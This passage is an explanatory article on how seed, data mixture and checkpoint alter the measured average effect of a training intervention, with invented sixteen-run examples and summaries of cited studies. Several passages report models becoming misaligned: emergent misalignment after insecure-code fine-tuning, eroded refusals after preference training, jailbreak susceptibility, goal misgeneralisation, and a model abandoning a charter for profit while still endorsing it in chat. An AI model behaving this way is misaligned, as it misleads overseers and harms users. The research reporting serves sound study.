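# Reporting the average effect of a training intervention when seed, data mixture and checkpoint change that effect

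## What an average effect of a training intervention is

The average effect of a training intervention is the mean change it causes in a measured behaviour of a model across a set of training runs. An intervention can be any deliberate change to how a model learns, such as an extra safety stage, a new data source or a different optimiser. The same intervention often has a larger effect in one setting than in another, and sometimes has the opposite effect, so the average means little unless the reader knows which runs it includes and how much each counted.

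### How training produces a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. One complete execution of the procedure is a training run, and it produces one model. Training usually has several stages, and *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the common order: pretraining on a large body of text, which gives the model general knowledge, then supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers, then preference optimisation, which pushes it towards the better-rated of two answers. The model at the end of pretraining is called the base model, and all training after pretraining is called post-training.

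Two runs of the same procedure rarely give the same result. A seed is the number that sets a run's controlled randomness, and what it controls depends on the experiment. In the small-model study in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026), the seed changed the initial weights and the stretch of data used for training. The seed is not of interest in itself, but it can change the result considerably. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

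The data mixture is the composition of the training data, including its sources, their proportions and the format. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers pretrained models on 25 corpora, some of which were well-known public collections and others made by remixing, deduplicating or filtering such collections. They did this at 14 model sizes and produced more than 30,000 checkpoints. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in training, so measuring a behaviour also involves choosing when in training to measure it.

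Two papers define "recipe" differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses it for everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, and treats a checkpoint as one sample from its recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) counts the seeds as part of the recipe. Whether a recipe works is therefore a question about many possible models under the first definition, but close to a question about a single model under the second.

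### Sixteen invented runs

Suppose a lab wants to know whether an intervention, an extra safety stage, reduces the percentage of test prompts on which the finished model misbehaves. The lab prepares four starting points for each of two data mixtures, A and B. From each starting point it trains two models, one without the intervention and one with it, which makes eight pairs and sixteen runs. The numbers in this example are made up.

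| Pair | Without (%) | With (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 42 | 16 | −26 |
| A2 | 40 | 18 | −22 |
| A3 | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| A4 | 38 | 24 | −14 |
| B1 | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| B2 | 32 | 40 | +8 |
| B3 | 28 | 40 | +12 |
| B4 | 30 | 46 | +16 |

Statisticians call anything that varies between runs a factor, and they call its settings levels. The lab has deliberately varied two factors with two levels each, the intervention (without or with) and the mixture (A or B). A cell is a combination of one level from each factor. Here there are four cells of four runs each, and the cell means make a 2×2 table.

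| | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| With | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Change | −20 | +10 | −5 |

A simple effect is the intervention's effect with every other factor held at one stated level. Write $\bar{y}$ for a cell mean, with 0 for "without" and 1 for "with". Then the simple effects are

$$\tau_A = \bar{y}_{1A} - \bar{y}_{0A} = 20 - 40 = -20$$

$$\tau_B = \bar{y}_{1B} - \bar{y}_{0B} = 40 - 30 = +10$$

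The intervention halves misbehaviour in mixture A and raises it by a third in mixture B. The main effect is the mean of the simple effects when every level of the other factor gets equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(+10) = -5$$

The average of −5 is calculated correctly, but a 5-point drop did not occur in either mixture or in any of the eight pairs. The closest pairs, A4 and B1, are each nine points away from it. Reporting the median instead would not help, because the median of the eight changes is also −5.

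An interaction is a difference between simple effects. In the table it is

$$\tau_B - \tau_A = 10 - (-20) = 30$$

and it comes out the same if one swaps the roles of the two factors. Moving from mixture A to mixture B lowers misbehaviour by 10 points without the intervention and raises it by 20 points with it, again a difference of 30. (Published interactions are sometimes half this size purely by convention. Sengupta's are, so that a reported 0.012 means that turning one change on shifts the other's benefit by about 0.024. On that convention the lab would report 15.)

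The intervention helps in A and harms in B, so this is a sign-changing interaction, which statisticians also call qualitative. Many interactions are milder and change only the size of the effect. Lu and colleagues gave copies of one partly pretrained model different text for the last stretch of pretraining, then gave all the copies identical post-training. Preference optimisation cut the rate at which the models refused harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points when the last stretch was ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points when it was text about safety, an interaction of 8.2 points. The equal-weight average is a drop of 28.1 points, which has the right direction and is off by about four points in either case. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an average of −20 and +10 isn't, because it has the wrong direction for one of the two cases.

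An average near zero can also hide a useful benefit. Sengupta tested five changes to a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, with two seeds for each. One change was a gate on the output of the attention layers, with other layers made narrower to keep the parameter count similar. Added alone to the plain baseline, the gate lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.019 nats. Across the 16 combinations, its mean effect on the loss was +0.0018, well within Sengupta's noise margin of ±0.0043. The baseline comparison used only one seed, but Sengupta puts the standard deviation between repeated runs at 0.0036, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Someone starting from the plain baseline therefore has a reason to add the gate, which the average alone would not show. The average also doesn't show whether someone who already uses all five changes should remove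 the gate, because Sengupta did not train a model with only the other four.

### The average is a choice of weights

Nothing in the sixteen runs makes half-and-half the right weighting. An average effect is a weighted mean of simple effects, and the main effect is the special case in which the weights are equal. If $w$ is the weight on mixture A, then

$$\tau(w) = w\,\tau_A + (1-w)\,\tau_B$$

and the same four cell means support quite different headlines.

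| Weight on A | Weight on B | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −20 |
| 80% | 20% | −14 |
| 50% | 50% | −5 |
| 33⅓% | 66⅔% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | +4 |
| 0% | 100% | +10 |

The intervention looks like a clear success with 80% of the weight on A, but it does harm with 20% on A. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) gives the general rule for a 2×2 table: when the weights change, the average moves by the change in weight times the interaction. Lowering the weight on B from 50% to 20% therefore moves the average by −0.3 × 30 = −9 points, from −5 to −14. When the interaction is zero, every weighted average of the simple effects is the same. A researcher who reports an average without its weights is in effect assuming that the interaction is small.

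A weight of 80% on mixture A means that eight runs in ten use mixture A, not that each run trains on a blend with 80% of its data from A. Such a blend would be a third mixture with its own simple effect, which the lab has not measured and has no basis for interpolating from the table.

The weights should come from the target population, the weighted set of runs or settings to which the average is meant to apply. Zhao and Ding give the example of a pilot study for a large programme in which one third of the population will receive level 1 of a second factor. The other two thirds will receive its baseline level, so weights of 2/3 for the baseline and 1/3 for level 1 can summarise the first factor's effect better than equal weights. If the lab expects to train eight in ten of its future models on mixture A, it should plan with an average effect of −14. For another lab that mostly uses B, the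 same data give an average effect of +4, so that lab should leave the intervention out.

Other fields include this dependence in their definitions. Conjoint experiments ask people to choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. The standard quantity is the effect of changing one attribute while holding the others fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those others. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) includes that distribution in the definition. Medical researchers face the problem when they apply a trial's result to a different group of patients. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) warns that an effect estimated in one population may not apply in another with a different make-up.

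Machine learning researchers usually choose these weights without noticing. A study that trains on only one mixture, for example, gives that mixture a weight of 100% and the other 0%. A team that used only mixture A would report −20, and a team that used only mixture B would report +10. The second paper would look like a failed replication of the first, although both teams had measured correctly. A study that uses only one seed, or measures behaviour only at the last checkpoint, likewise gives that seed or checkpoint all the weight.

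Statistical software can also determine which effect is reported. A common analysis fits a regression with terms for the intervention, the mixture and their product. Zhao and Ding show that the coefficient on the intervention depends on how the analyst codes the other factor. If mixture A is 0 and mixture B is 1, the coefficient is the simple effect in A, −20. If the codes are swapped, it is the simple effect in B, +10. If the analyst codes both factors as −1 and +1, twice the coefficient is the main effect, −5. All three regressions fit the sixteen runs equally well, and the coefficient may be labeled "effect of intervention" in all three outputs.

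In an analysis of public models, how much each training recipe counts toward the average depends on which models people happened to publish. König and colleagues point out that a researcher who pools many model families to get enough data estimates an average over the distribution of recipes in the sample. That average matches the effect for a particular target recipe if the effect is the same across recipes. Otherwise the two may differ, and collecting more models of the same kinds will not remove the difference.

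### On average, in the next run, in this model

Readers tend to take a single average as the answer to three separate questions: whether the intervention helps on average, whether it will help in their next run, and whether it helped a particular model.

The average does answer the question about the recipe, provided the weights fit. König and colleagues write the effect of a treatment $a$ on an outcome $y$, for a recipe $\psi$, as a difference of two expected values:

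$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

Here $y(a)$ is the outcome with the treatment and $y(\varnothing)$ the outcome without it. The ideal experiment would train many models each way and compare the means, but nobody can afford this at the scale of the largest models. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a set of repeated trainings of the language model BERT and a method for comparing training procedures by their average behaviour over seeds. The average is the right quantity for somebody who will train many models and cares about the total, or who wants to know whether an idea has any merit.

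Someone about to train one model needs to predict the effect on that model rather than the average effect. If they know they will use mixture B, the simple effect of +10 is a much better guide than −5, but the spread matters too, since the four pairs in B range from +4 to +16. If they don't know which mixture they will get, and each is equally likely, the data support forecasting either a large improvement or a moderate deterioration, with about even odds, but not a small improvement.

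Choi and colleagues found the same gap in real runs, although they measured the score a recipe reaches rather than the change an intervention makes. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large 59 times to detect hallucinated answers, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but twelve scored below 0.70, several of them close to chance. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run produced. Of the 36 recipes they tested, 27 had a mean above the threshold of 0.70, but 15 of those 27 fell below it in more than 10% of runs. More runs would have made each mean more precise, but the mean still wouldn't have shown how often a recipe fails.

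Knowing whether the intervention helped one particular model requires comparing it with the same model trained without the intervention, which usually does not exist. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) defines effects for each unit first (a patient, a field, or here a model) and only then averages them over a stated population. Only one of each unit's possible outcomes can be observed. For example, no one can observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Model training comes closer to avoiding this problem than medicine does, because a lab can return to the same starting point and train a twin without the intervention. The lab in the example did this and found that misbehaviour went from 30% to 34% in pair B1. Even then, the difference includes the effect of any randomness that the twins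 do not share.

Most people who download a model have no matching model to compare it with, and often no score for the model itself. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), which describes a system for retrieving passages from past conversations, is unusually clear about this. Its headline accuracy figure is an estimate for the method over five seeds. The original experiment saved none of its five models, and the model available for download was trained later, with a single seed.

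Measuring the downloaded model directly would give its score, but not the effect of the intervention on it. The treated model from pair B1 misbehaves on 34% of prompts, which is four percentage points higher than its untreated twin. Someone who could compare it only with the average untreated model in the example, which misbehaves on 35%, would conclude that the intervention had helped this model slightly.

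## How the random seed changes an intervention's effect

Training the same way with a new seed gives a different model, with or without the intervention. Sometimes the new seed also changes the size of the intervention's effect, but you can't tell whether this has happened by comparing only two runs.

### What a seed fixes

A seed usually sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. When van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models for *PolyPythias*, the seed also changed the training sequences themselves, because the software shuffled documents before cutting them into sequences of equal length. Post-training starts from a finished base model, so the seed controls less. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a post-training seed that set only the order of the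 examples. Other fine-tuning methods create some new weights, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, lists initial parameter values and batch order among the things a fine-tuning seed changes.

Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different models, because the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) combines partial sums computed in parallel can vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can change the total very slightly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced a very different model.

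Chang and colleagues measured how quickly such differences grow. They started three runs of a one-billion-parameter model from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between runs by a few parts in a million. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. They also fully retrained a published base model with its original seed, and the new weights ended up 94% as far from the original weights as the weights from a run with a different seed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly.

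For a long pretraining run, then, the seed mostly identifies the run, and reusing it may not reproduce the same training. Two models, one trained with an intervention and one without, are a matched pair only if they continue from the same saved checkpoint, as the pairs in the sixteen invented runs do. Training both from scratch with seed 7 is not enough.

### A shift in both arms, or a change in the effect

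Researchers call the runs with the intervention one arm of the experiment and the runs without it the other. Write $y_{0s}$ and $y_{1s}$ for the scores of the untreated and treated models with seed $s$. Then

$$y_{0s} = \mu + u_s + e_{0s}$$

$$y_{1s} = \mu + \tau + u_s + v_s + e_{1s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean without the intervention and $\tau$ is the average effect. The term $u_s$ is a shift that the seed gives to both arms alike, and $v_s$ is the amount by which the effect at that seed departs from the average. The $e$ terms are the randomness that each run has to itself, such as GPU rounding or luck in the test. Subtracting one line from the other gives

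$$y_{1s} - y_{0s} = \tau + v_s + (e_{1s} - e_{0s})$$

If both arms share the shift $u_s$, it cancels in the difference between them, leaving the simple effect $\tau + v_s$. If $v_s$ varies between seeds, so does the simple effect, which means that seed and intervention interact.

Suppose a lab has one run in each arm and sees misbehaviour fall by 18 points. The fall could reflect the average effect, a peculiarity of this seed or noise. If the two runs used different seeds, it could also reflect how those seeds shift misbehaviour regardless of the intervention. No analysis can separate these parts from a single number. Testing the two models on ten times as many prompts would measure each model more precisely, but it would not separate the average effect from the effects of the seeds.

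Running several pairs only partly shows whether the seed changes the intervention's effect. Suppose the four starting points in mixture A are base models from four pretraining seeds. If the seed only shifted both arms by the same amount, the four changes would be equal, and the starting point with the most misbehaviour before the intervention would also have the most after it. Instead, the changes range from −26 to −14 points, and pair A1 has both the highest untreated score (42%) and the lowest treated score (16%). This suggests that the seed and the intervention interact, but each starting point has only one run per arm, so noise across the eight runs could produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, the lab would have to repeat the post-training several times from A1 and from A4. If the changes clustered near −26 for A1 and near −14 for A4, the starting points would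 explain the difference. Noise would explain it if the changes from both starting points were scattered over the whole range.

For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Kathleen Fraser and three colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, separately on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. The untreated model is the same for all five seeds, so any difference between the seeds' scores is also a difference in the measured effect of fine-tuning.

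The scores of 0.73 and 0.82 came from Llama after four epochs on Dolly, and the gap between them amounts to about 40 requests. Part of the gap may be due to chance in the test, because the models' responses were generated partly at random. It is also the widest gap among twenty combinations of model, dataset and epoch, so it isn't a measure of the typical difference between seeds. The direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations of open model and dataset. It lowered harmfulness in the closed model GPT-4o-mini, where Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service applies its own safety measures.

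*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) measures emergent misalignment separately for each of two seeds. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. The effect is the difference in alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 10, between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code. A larger difference means more misalignment.

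| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

In three of the models, the effect is statistically significant with only one seed, and Schreiber and Goldstein call these cases inconsistent. The significance tests don't show that the seed switched the effect on and off, because they compare each effect with zero and not with the effect at the other seed. An effect of 1.34 is not significant in one row while an effect of 1.02 is significant in another, presumably because the scores in the first were noisier. All ten effects have the same sign. The estimates for Llama doubled and those for Qwen3-30B-Base nearly tripled from one seed to the other. This suggests that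 the seed changes the size of the effect, but with one pair of models per seed, the noise in each pair could also explain the difference.

### Pretraining seeds and post-training seeds

A lab can repeat all of training with a new seed or only the post-training, which takes far less compute. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a full pretraining run of a one-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours and a post-training run took about 30. Safety researchers have therefore mostly kept the base model fixed and varied the seed after pretraining.

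Chang and colleagues varied both the pretraining seed and the post-training seed. They took base models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining seeds for each mixture, and gave every base model the same safety post-training with two post-training seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times. The prompts disguise harmful requests that a model should refuse, and the researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. They then correlated these failure rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly across the prompts.

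| What the two models have in common | All 25 mixtures | Main mixture only |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same mixture and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | – | 0.844 |
| The same mixture, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither mixture nor pretraining run | 0.779 | – |

Changing the post-training seed hardly affected which prompts a model failed on. Changing the pretraining seed affected this considerably, and changing the data mixture as well added little. The order of these three effects by size was the same in all 25 mixtures.

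The second row of the table comes from retraining one base model twice with its original seed. Models built on these reruns resembled models built on the original only slightly more than models from a different seed did. Sharing just the initial weights or just the data order made no detectable difference, since both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, against 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Two models built on the same base model therefore agree because they share a trained network, and sharing its seed adds little to that agreement.

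Suppose researchers check a result by repeating the experiment with ten post-training seeds on one base model. They will get a more precise estimate of the intervention's effect on that model, but will learn very little about its effect on another. They need new pretraining runs to find out whether the effect depends on the pretraining run.

However, the correlations are only indirect evidence of such an interaction. All 150 models received the safety training, so the correlations reflect the models' behavior after training, not how much the training changed each model. They also concern which prompts a model fails to refuse, rather than how often it fails. The data mixture accounted for about half of the variance in the overall failure rate but had little influence on which prompts the failures occurred on. Even for the overall rate, comparing one run per arm is unreliable. When Chang and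 colleagues compared two mixtures using one model each, the models ranked in the opposite order from the six-model means in 23.4% of cases.

The fine-tuning seed can matter more than the pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT models in which a new fine-tuning seed changed more of a model's answers than a new pretraining seed did, and all the variation Fraser and her colleagues found came from fine-tuning.

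### When seeds fall into two groups

In the experiments described so far, changing the seed moved scores slightly up or down. In some other experiments, the runs split into two separate groups depending on the seed. This happened with the hallucination detectors of Choi and colleagues, where almost no run scored near the mean.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, produced such groups on purpose, using at least 80 seeds for every setting. In one experiment, they trained small models to turn statements into questions, using training examples that fitted two rules. A model could move the main verb's auxiliary, which is correct in English, or move whichever auxiliary came first. The rules agree on simple sentences but not on "The dog that can swim is barking", where the second rule gives "Can the dog that swim is barking?" On test sentences where the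 rules disagree, a model with the correct rule scores 100% and a model with the other scores 0%. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70%, so the mean summarized them fairly. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

A change in the training data then mainly changes how likely each run is to succeed. Zhao and colleagues took a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with some multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 runs scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some runs still scored near 0%, while the rest scored 25% (the score for guessing) or more. When the share of exam questions was above 20%, all the runs scored about 25% or better. Someone who trained only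 one model at 5% and one at 10% might have concluded either that the extra exam questions had no effect or that they were decisive, depending on which runs they happened to get.

These groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right answers, so pass-or-fail scoring does not fully explain them. The split was not visible in the loss on the training text, which formed one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds. Sometimes a split is visible in the loss. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary pretraining procedure that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

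The seed can also change which goal a model pursues without reducing its skill. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The agents differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the mazes. Each agent was then given a choice between a yellow gem, which matched the original goal's colour, and a line of another colour, which matched its shape. When the line was red, most agents chose the gem. When it was green, many of the same 100 agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Most were as capable as before. A trained agent needs about four steps to reach an object, compared with about 96 for an agent moving at random.

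The agents seem to differ in their preferences because they detect colour differently. An agent receives the maze as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find the yellow line through either one and earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the green grid can see a green line, but one that relies on the red grid can see only the gem. In a further 100 agents, trained on a plain black background, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between the gem and a red line, but the first choice accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the second. They also trained 512 agents on a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable, so an experiment with a handful of seeds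 would almost certainly have missed it.

In both the grammar and the maze experiments, training rewarded two solutions equally and the seed helped to settle which one a model learned. An intervention on such a behaviour can have an average effect that no run shows. Suppose every run ends in one of two groups, with misbehaviour on 10% or on 60% of test prompts. Without the intervention, half of the runs land in the bad group. With it, 30% do. The means are

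$$0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 10 = 35$$

$$0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 10 = 25$$

The average effect is therefore −10 points, the change in probability times the distance between the groups: $(0.3 - 0.5) \times (60 - 10)$. But each pair of runs differs by either 0 or 50 points. The two means don't show how many pairs differ by each amount, because that depends on how the outcome of a treated run relates to the outcome of its untreated counterpart.

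| Without (%) | With (%) | Change (points) | Share of pairs if the intervention only rescues bad runs | Share of pairs if the two runs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 30% | 15% |
| 60 | 10 | −50 | 20% | 35% |
| 10 | 60 | +50 | 0% | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 35% |

An intervention that only improves bad runs never makes a run worse, whereas if the two runs in each pair are unrelated, 15% of pairs show a much worse result with the intervention. Both cases have the same average effect and the same spread of scores within each arm, so telling them apart requires pairs of runs that differ only in the intervention. A lab with a single unrelated run in each arm has a 50% chance of seeing no change and a 15% chance of seeing a large change in the wrong direction.

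An intervention that lowered both groups by 10 points, to 0% and 50%, without changing the odds of a bad run would also have an average effect of −10. The average would then describe well what happens to a run. For the intervention in the table, it is more useful to know that the risk of a bad run falls from 50% to 30%.

### Measures that barely move

Many effects persist when the seed changes. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2, a small language model, with training text meant to strengthen a grammatical preference. Over five fine-tuning seeds, the effect was 0.76, 0.68, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.66. The average, 0.73, is a good forecast for a sixth seed. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each. The new method's worst run beat the old method's best run on all four measures, so comparing any single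 run of each would have shown the new method ahead.

Overall prediction error often varies little across seeds too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimated the lowest loss a training method could reach with a fixed amount of data. The estimates varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, while one intervention, averaging the outputs of several models, lowered the estimated loss by 0.09. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes and found consistent accuracy in all but two of the fifty runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss.

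Models trained with different seeds can get similar total scores but answer individual questions differently. The models of van der Wal and colleagues agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined next-word predictions in the same family of models. Different seeds ended with similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the", but for rare words they agreed less at the end of training than before it began. Late in training, predictions became more similar across seeds in the larger models but not in the smallest. This gives some reason to expect seeds to matter less to predictions at larger scale, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and Chang and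 colleagues still found a clear difference between pretraining runs at one billion.

The contrast between steady and unsteady measures is sharpest within a single set of runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared training data and methods by accuracy, using one run for each, and then they retrained one configuration with two more seeds.

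| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 1.00 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 1.00 |

Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three seeds, more than any effect of data or method they had measured, and this invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The base model had scored 77.2%, so fine-tuning seemed to lower accuracy by about one point with two of the seeds and by more than eight with the third.

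The seed did not change the language of the reasoning. The base model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, and the fine-tuned model did so with every seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that a measure at its ceiling has little room to vary, and they put more weight on the length of the reasoning, which fell from about 1,000 words in the base model to between 132 and 152, depending on the seed. A single run would have given a nearly correct estimate for these two behaviours, but not for the share of answers without the requested final line, which ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three runs.

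## How the data mixture and the checkpoint change an intervention's effect

A lab chooses its data mixture and which checkpoint to measure, whereas seeds vary by chance. Both choices can change the size of an intervention's effect, and sometimes whether it helps or harms. In some real experiments, the same intervention had different effects in different mixtures even though misbehaviour without it was almost the same. In the sixteen invented runs, misbehaviour without the intervention did differ between the two mixtures, which a careful reader might take as a sign that the intervention's effect could differ too.

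### Models that match before training and diverge during it

Lu and colleagues, who found that safety text preserved refusals, compared it with five other sources. They copied a one-billion-parameter model after about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining, then trained each copy, or branch, on another 500 million tokens from a single source: ordinary web text, web text with a different quality filter, discussion of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematical web pages or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the branches then received the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning included examples of refusing harmful requests. The preference data rewarded helpfulness, so any loss of refusals during preference training was a side effect.

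After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two were also about a point apart on general ability and on following instructions. Three seeds are too few to prove that the branches were equal, but the small gap in refusals favoured the web branch. Preference optimisation then lowered refusals on three public sets of harmful requests by these amounts, in percentage points:

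| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Mean | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%. Comparing the two just before preference optimisation would have given no reason to expect this result. Lu and colleagues could not locate the difference within the network. In the one pair of runs they examined, preference optimisation changed the weights of both branches by the same relative amount.

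The size of the safety text's benefit also depends on the comparison. A seventh model, which skipped the extra 500 million tokens, lost 37.8 points. Safety text therefore reduced the loss by 8.2 points compared with web text and by 13.8 points compared with no extra text. The mathematical and filtered web text gave no protection relative to ordinary web text, and the discussion of AI behaviour gave very little. The synthetic educational text contained no safety material, yet after preference optimisation that branch's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's.

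The three seeds varied the post-training and the evaluation, but not the last part of pretraining. Separate pretraining runs can differ a lot, so the small spread between seeds (0.9 points around the 8.2) probably understates the uncertainty. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence in further experiments, where they trained new branches.

Two of these branches trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Preference optimisation reduced performance on the three test sets by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points (a mean of about 21) when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points (a mean of about 36) when it came first. A list of data sources and proportions would be identical for the two branches.

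The contrast also appeared in a second model family, Pythia, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch lost 10.5. This comparison is less clean because the safety branch started almost five points lower, but it still finished ten points higher. The effect does not require preference optimisation. Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the original pair of branches to find greatest common divisors. Both branches learned the task equally well, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1.

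The protection faded when the extra text came later in pretraining. (The first figure below is 9.1 rather than 8.2 because these results include test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

| Tokens before the extra text | Extra text as a share of these | Refusal saved by safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

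The middle figure is very uncertain because its standard deviation across seeds is 4.5 points. A model that has trained for longer may be harder to change, or 500 million tokens may be too small a share of its training. Lu and colleagues tested the second explanation by shortening the extra text at the earliest checkpoint. A tenth of the text still had a clear effect, but a hundredth had almost none, so the share matters, though the length of earlier training may matter too. A lab that trains on trillions of tokens should not expect an eight-point effect from the same 500 million.

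### When later data overrides earlier data

Data that comes after an intervention can matter as much as data that comes before it. Alignment midtraining continues pretraining on documents about how an AI should behave, before any fine-tuning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this method with a fictional job in which the model picks a ship for a trade route. The midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when another ship would be more profitable. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favour the same ship, and tested it on cases in which the two conflict.

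The model followed the charter in 90% of these cases. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones in which profit wins, it followed the charter in only 13%. In conversation, both versions explained and endorsed the charter about equally, so chat tests would not have revealed the change. The training method also mattered. In another model, the uplift in charter-following from midtraining was 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

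The effect of midtraining also depended on which rules the fine-tuning data covered. Five of the charter's seven rules appeared in both the midtraining documents and the fine-tuning examples, and models followed these whether or not they had been midtrained on the charter. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents, which raised compliance with them by 34 points in the largest model, from 19% to 53%. Averaging this with the zero effect on the other five rules gives about 10 points, which doesn't match the effect on either group.

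### The checkpoint as a factor

The checkpoint is an unusual factor, because its levels have a fixed order and a single run passes through all of them. If $t$ is the amount of training since the intervention, the effect at that point is

$$\tau_t = \bar{y}_{1t} - \bar{y}_{0t}$$

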